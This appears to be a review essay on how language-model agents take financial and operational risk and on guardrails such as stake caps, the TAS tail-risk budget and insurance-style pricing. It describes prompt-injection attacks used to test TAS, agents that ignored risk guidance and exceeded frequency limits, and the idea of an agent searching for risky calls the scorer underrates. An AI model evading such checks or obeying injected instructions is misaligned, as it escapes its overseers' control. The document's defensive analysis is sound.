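To separate the two, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet for both versions. The model had to stake the maximum whenever it played in one version, but could stake any amount up to the maximum in the other. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini each played 50 games per version at each maximum, with all five additions in the prompt. The table shows their average bankruptcy rates.

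| Maximum bet | Must stake the maximum | May stake less |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% |

The models went broke more often when they were free to bet less, so the wider betting range can't be the whole explanation. But requiring a large stake discouraged some models from playing. When the required stake was $70, GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of games and never bet again after a first loss.

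Gemini played every game under both rules at that maximum, and went broke in 20% of games with the compulsory stake and 62% with the free choice. Its average bet was smaller when it could choose ($48 against $65), but it played about twice as many rounds. Counting only bankruptcies within the first $200 staked narrows the gap to 18% with the compulsory stake and 34% with the free choice. With none of the five prompt additions, two of the three models never went broke under either rule.

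A further experiment gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one more freedom at a time.

| Rule | Bankrupt |
|---|---|
| The program sets a stake of $70 | 2% |
| The model picks a stake of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks again every round, up to the whole balance | 80% |

The model went bankrupt much more often when it could revise its stake after a loss. With a constant stake it usually stopped at its first loss, while with a revisable one it played about 16 rounds. The constant stake may itself have ended some games, since a $70 loss leaves only $30, too little for another full stake. Even so, raising the cap made little difference once the model could revise its stake. A limit on rounds or total losses would address this failure more directly than a stake cap, though Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

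### Long shots or mistakes

Most of the betting looks like error. With a maximum of $70, GPT-4o-mini bet about $21 on average and lost its money over many moderate bets, whereas the trader with S-shaped utility that Armstrong and colleagues analysed would have held the largest permitted position whenever it was behind. Instructing models to maximise expected value also narrowed the gap between the two betting rules in every model that received the instruction, which should not happen if the models preferred extreme outcomes. Gemini fits this explanation less well, since about two-fifths of its bankruptcies under the free choice came from a single large first bet.

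A second task tests the preference for extremes more directly. In each round the model can stop or choose one of three gambles, which pay 9 times the stake with probability 10%, 3.6 times with probability 25%, or 1.8 times with probability 50%. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, so average payoff can't explain a preference for the first. In the versions for the four commercial models, only the most and least risky gambles had equal means. With an instruction to set a target, the models chose the riskiest gamble in 38% to 42% of decisions, compared with 26% to 32% without it, and the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%.

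The models behind these averages differed widely. Without a target, Gemini chose the riskiest gamble 88% of the time and Gemma less than 1% of the time. The percentages for the two GPT models are unreliable because many of their replies broke off before the final decision.

A target can make long shots sensible even in a losing game. Without a stake cap, a player who needs to turn $100 into $900 has a 10% chance with one bet on the riskiest gamble. A player who staked everything on the safest gamble each time would need four wins in a row, with a probability of about 6%. But a player with a fixed target should stop on reaching it, and by a strict count the models raised their targets during play in 25% to 37% of games.

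In this second task, the stake cap mattered more than the freedom to choose a stake. When the model had to stake the maximum, raising that maximum from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from 5.8% to 46.5%. Letting it stake less mainly made games longer. The slot-machine result about free choice therefore doesn't fully hold even in a similar game. All six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

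### Two fleets of trading agents

The largest record of language models trading comes from DX Research Group, the company that ran them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its fleets. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded 12 highly speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second, which started in June, trades perpetual futures, which are contracts that have no expiry date and let traders use borrowed money to bet on a price. It has had between 500 and 599 agents, with about 100 active at a time, and most trade with imaginary money at live prices.

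Users of both fleets write instructions and set five sliders from 1 to 5, including one for risk tolerance and one for trading frequency. In the second fleet, each step up in risk tolerance went with about 0.43 more leverage (position size divided by the money backing it). Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the asset's volatility over the previous day. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile, but median leverage was 5 in all six.

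At a leverage of 5, a price move of roughly 20% against a position uses up the money behind it, and the exchange then closes the position, which is called liquidation. A 20% move is about 13 times the standard deviation of daily price changes in the least volatile group, and about 2.3 times in the most volatile. The share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% to 4.3% between those groups. A per-step VaR limit would have required smaller positions in the more volatile assets, whereas constant leverage lets risk grow with volatility.

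Liquidations accounted for 205 of the 6,400 positions and 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed recent price trends with the frequency slider at its maximum had 128 of the liquidations (62%). These agents held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all other positions. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. But users chose these settings themselves, so the record doesn't establish that frequent trading caused the losses. Users who wanted the most active trend-following agents may also have wanted more risk in other ways.

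A slider limits an agent's trading only if the program that places orders enforces it. In the first fleet, the sliders took precedence over users' written instructions. In the second, agents often exceeded the frequency slider's limit because the written instructions called for more trades. Asking agents to calculate their own risk didn't help either. Agents that stated how far the price was from liquidation took positions of the same size as those that didn't, and 5.8% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.2% for the other agents. Barton and colleagues think the statement was a sign of an aggressive trade and not a cause of the losses.

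### Exits that the agent does not control

Barton and colleagues also compared the agents' own exits with a rule that closes each position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule did better by 0.39% per position (uncertainty range 0.21% to 0.57%). About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding the 205 liquidations. Of 16 automatic exit rules, 11 clearly beat the agents' own exits, but none made a profit on average.

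The simulated exchange filled orders at the current price, while a real stop order in a fast market may fill at a much worse price. Automatic exits can also fail. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Opening each position and placing its protective order in a single step would avoid this.

The record has other limits. The simulator charged no funding fees and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would. On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents used the same model, so the results are weak evidence about other models. Barton and colleagues checked whether particular trading days affected their main findings and report three earlier claims that they had to withdraw, but outsiders can't inspect the raw records, which contain user identifiers. Published trading studies often lack basic safeguards. Xia, You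 and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 systems in *Agentic Trading* and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

Leverage had almost no correlation with volatility, so the agents do not seem to have chosen it to seek extremes. They did take somewhat larger positions in more volatile assets, and part of the attraction to these assets came from the display. The program showed each agent the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded assets. Agents chose the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. A designer could therefore reduce some of the exposure by changing the display, without changing the caps.

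### Caps on prediction-market bets

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, separate an agent's forecasts from its bets altogether. Their system, Raven-Agent, trades contracts on the prediction market Polymarket that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A language model estimates the probability p that a contract will pay, and a fixed program compares it with the price q. If the agent's wealth is W, the stake is

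¼ × (p − q)/(1 − q) × W.

This is a quarter of the Kelly bet, which maximises expected logarithmic wealth. Wang and colleagues use a quarter because p is only an estimate. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the full Kelly bet is a fifth of wealth, which is what the logarithmic agent stakes in the game of two bets.

The program then checks each order against caps on the stake, on all open positions together and on contracts about the same event. It also closes any position that has lost more than a set fraction of its cost. Once total wealth has fallen too far below its peak, the program allows no new positions, but this doesn't close existing ones, so losses can continue. The language model can't override any of these rules.

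One of the archived trades shows why a confident forecaster needs a stake cap. The market price implied a 34.6% chance that oil would stay below $100, while the model's estimate was 82%. The full Kelly bet would have been 72.5% of the agent's wealth, and the quarter-Kelly bet was still 18.1%. If the market-implied probability was right, either bet had a 65.4% chance of losing the whole stake.

Wang and colleagues replayed archived decisions under five rules, with the forecasts and prices unchanged.

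| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to 3.2% |
| Stake proportional to p − q | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 if p − q exceeds five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to 6.8% |
| $10, with Raven-Agent's filters and caps | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to 11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's own stakes, filters and caps | 42 | 15.9% | 3.8% to 30.0% |

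The caps were never tested on their own. The fourth rule adds a limit on exposure to each event, but it also rejects old data, low-confidence forecasts and contracts with little trading. Its advantage over the third rule is small compared with the uncertainty. The fifth rule does much better than the fourth, but it makes the same trades with different stakes. The replay held every position until the event was decided, so it didn't test the rule for closing losing positions. With 90 earlier trades added and every stake set to $10, the return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%.

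The second rule, which bet more where the forecast differed most from the market, multiplied the losses, so the model was often most wrong where it predicted the largest gain. Raven-Agent also tends to bet that dramatic events won't happen. Such bets can resemble selling protection, but a buyer of these contracts can't lose more than the stake. A stake cap therefore limits the loss on each bet, and the cap per event limits how many bets can fail together.

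Wang and colleagues also cite a live trial called Prediction Arena, in which six frontier models each traded $10,000 for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%. They report that the models frequently ignored risk guidance in the prompt, but that a hard cap of 15% of wealth per market held. Because the cap applied to each market separately, it couldn't stop losses in different markets from adding up.

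### Checking tool calls against a shared budget

A carried-over budget is meant to deal with that accumulation. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies one to agents that use tools, such as programs that send email or delete files. Its system, TAS, uses fixed rules and a second language model's assessment to give each tool call a safety cost. A run starts with a budget of 20, and TAS subtracts the cost of each completed call.

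Before each call, TAS works as follows:

1. It samples 200 possible outcomes of the call and calculates their costs.
2. It takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. The weights rise by only about 5% across this tail, so the result is almost the same as ES at the 5% level.
3. If the result is below the remaining budget, the call goes ahead. If it equals the budget, the call goes ahead and the run then stops.
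4. If the result is above the budget, TAS rejects the call and asks for another action. After several failed attempts, often three, it gives a safe standard reply and ends the run.

Under the fixed rules alone, reading low-risk data uses about 0.4 units of the risk budget, while an irreversible high-risk action inside the organisation uses at least 13.2. The budget would allow one such action but not two, whereas a limit of 20 applied to each call separately would allow any number.

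Pan and colleagues tested TAS mainly on attacks. In a direct injection, the attacker puts harmful instructions in the user's request. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides them in data that a tool returns. The table shows the attacks' average success rate across four models.

| Version | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Full TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| Without the sequential model of the run | 57.2% | 37.8% |
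| Equal weights within the tail | 62.5% | 38.7% |
| One sampled outcome | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Average cost instead of tail cost | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| Without the budget | 85.5% | 55.0% |

TAS reduced successful attacks by 41% and 39%, based on the averages in the paper's results table, although the paper's text gives 48% and 70%. The models' success rate on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, at 63.6% compared with 61.8% without a defence, but TAS required 2.3 times as much computation.

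Replacing the tail with the average removed most of the benefit, which supports looking at the tail. Making the weights equal should barely have affected the score, since they were almost equal already, yet direct attacks succeeded much more often. The results may vary a lot between runs, or this version may have differed in some other way.

None of these versions replaces the shared budget with a separate limit on each call. Removing the budget also removes the threshold, so it shows only that the system needs some threshold. The evidence on checking each step separately comes from rival systems such as GuardAgent. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time under TAS and 5.0% under GuardAgent. The agent completed 63% of its tasks with TAS and 35% with GuardAgent. But the two systems also assess risk differently, so the comparison can't show how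 much the shared budget contributed. TAS wrongly flagged 37% of harmless cases.

These tests also don't show how TAS would handle an agent that seeks extreme outcomes. The agent in them follows instructions planted by an attacker, and doesn't favour rare large payoffs or misjudge their odds. An agent that profited from risky actions would have a reason to search for calls whose risk the scorer underestimates.

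### Why a limit on the next step does not limit the total

Pan and colleagues say their goal is to limit the tail of the total cost, but the rule checks only the next call against the remaining budget. Passing that check on every call doesn't guarantee the limit on the total, and they don't prove that it does.

Suppose each call has a 1% chance of losing 90 and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is 18, which is below the budget of 20, so the call goes ahead. If the call loses nothing, the budget stays at 20 and the next identical call goes ahead too. The first loss uses up the budget and stops the run.

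| Calls planned | Chance of an accident | Average total cost in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18 |
| 2 | 2% | 36 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 90 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 90 |

The second call is enough to break the intended limit. The rule ensures that the run can exceed its budget only once, because no call can pass after that, but it doesn't limit how far that one call can exceed the budget. Sampling can also miss rare accidents. If an accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 98% chance that 200 sampled outcomes will not include it.

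Any budget that falls only when losses occur has this weakness, so a safer system would charge for each call's risk in advance.

### Charging for risk in advance

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a risk cap modelled on insurance. Before an agent acts, a fixed program prices the action by comparing its possible loss with that of a safe alternative. The program allows the action only if the price fits within the remaining reserve, which shrinks as more actions are allowed. Otherwise it substitutes a safer action, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out, or drafting a large refund for a person to approve.

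The scheme also divides one overall probability of failure among the steps. Suppose 50 of the calls in the example above share a 1% failure probability equally. Each may then exceed its reserve with a probability of at most 0.02%, which keeps the chance that any of them does so to at most 1% over the whole run. Since each call has a 1% chance of costing 90, it needs a reserve of 90, and the scheme would refuse the first call if the budget were 20. As with VaR, this guarantee alone doesn't limit the size of the loss when a reserve falls short.

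Chen applied the scheme to database changes, customer refunds and records of agents doing retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' proposed authority ranged from 289 to 6,457, so a single budget would not suit every task. In a live test on a database, the scheme prevented losses from all three models at a low budget. This is a weak test of the pricing, because a low enough budget blocks almost every risky action whatever its price. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after a refusal. An agent that repeats its proposals could be pushing against its limit or just trying to finish its task.

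The scheme exempts some actions, including refunds below a fixed amount. On its own, this exemption would let an agent split one large refund into many small exempt ones. Chen cites a companion paper that proves a no-splitting property within a single accounting period or task, but this protection depends on the program linking the small refunds to each other.
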